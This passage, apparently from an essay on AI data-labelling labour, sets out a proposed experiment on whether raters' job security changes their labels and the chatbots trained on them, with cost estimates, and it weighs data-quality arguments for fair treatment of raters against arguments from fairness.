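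Next, researchers would train several reward models on each group's labels, because two training runs on the same data can give slightly different results. They would then train a chatbot against each reward model to see whether differences in the labels changed its behaviour on questions where reasonable people disagree.

As with pay, detecting a shift of 3 percentage points would take about 4,400 independent labels in each group. But labels from the same rater are correlated. If each person labelled 100 comparisons and the correlation, ρ, was 0.02, each group would need about 13,100 labels from 131 people. At $5 a label, two groups would cost around $131,000. A higher ρ would raise the cost, and so would assigning whole teams, which might be necessary to stop people without a guarantee from learning that others had one.

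A null result would not rule out slower effects, because twelve weeks is too short to show what a workforce learns in two years. The experiment also would not test strain from disturbing material. To study that strain, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest comparing ratings made under neutral and deliberately stressful conditions. This would need ethical review because it could harm people who have already been through trauma.

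### Data quality and fairness as separate reasons

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that if raters' psychological state affects their labels, then support, fair pay and limits on disturbing content are partly engineering decisions. They offer this as a reason for better conditions in addition to the ethical one. The union's researchers also argue that better conditions would improve the technology. This argument is attractive because a company may be more willing to spend money on its product than on its contractors.

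A critic of exploitation could object that the quality argument makes fair treatment depend on usefulness. If the experiment found that frightened raters were more careful, the argument would favour keeping them frightened. It also gives a developer no reason to treat raters fairly if their work ends up unused, and very little reason if a model judge could replace them. And where poor conditions do harm the data, a company might find it cheaper to add another layer of checking than to offer raters contracts.

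The reply is that a company can have a duty to pay for hours worked, or to explain a suspension, whether or not doing so improves the labels. If doing so also improves the labels, the company has a second reason to do it, which doesn't weaken the duty.

This answers the objection in principle but leaves a practical difficulty, because the two reasons can justify different amounts of security. Suppose that a month's notice for every rater would cost a vendor $100,000 a year and prevent $60,000 worth of bad data. On quality alone, the vendor should refuse. Anyone who thinks raters are owed the notice has to justify the remaining $40,000 on grounds of fairness, and a campaign that has talked only about data quality won't have prepared anyone for that argument. Claims for unpaid wages, like those against Scale AI, avoid this difficulty because what a company owes for an hour's work doesn't depend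 on how much the labels later improved a model.
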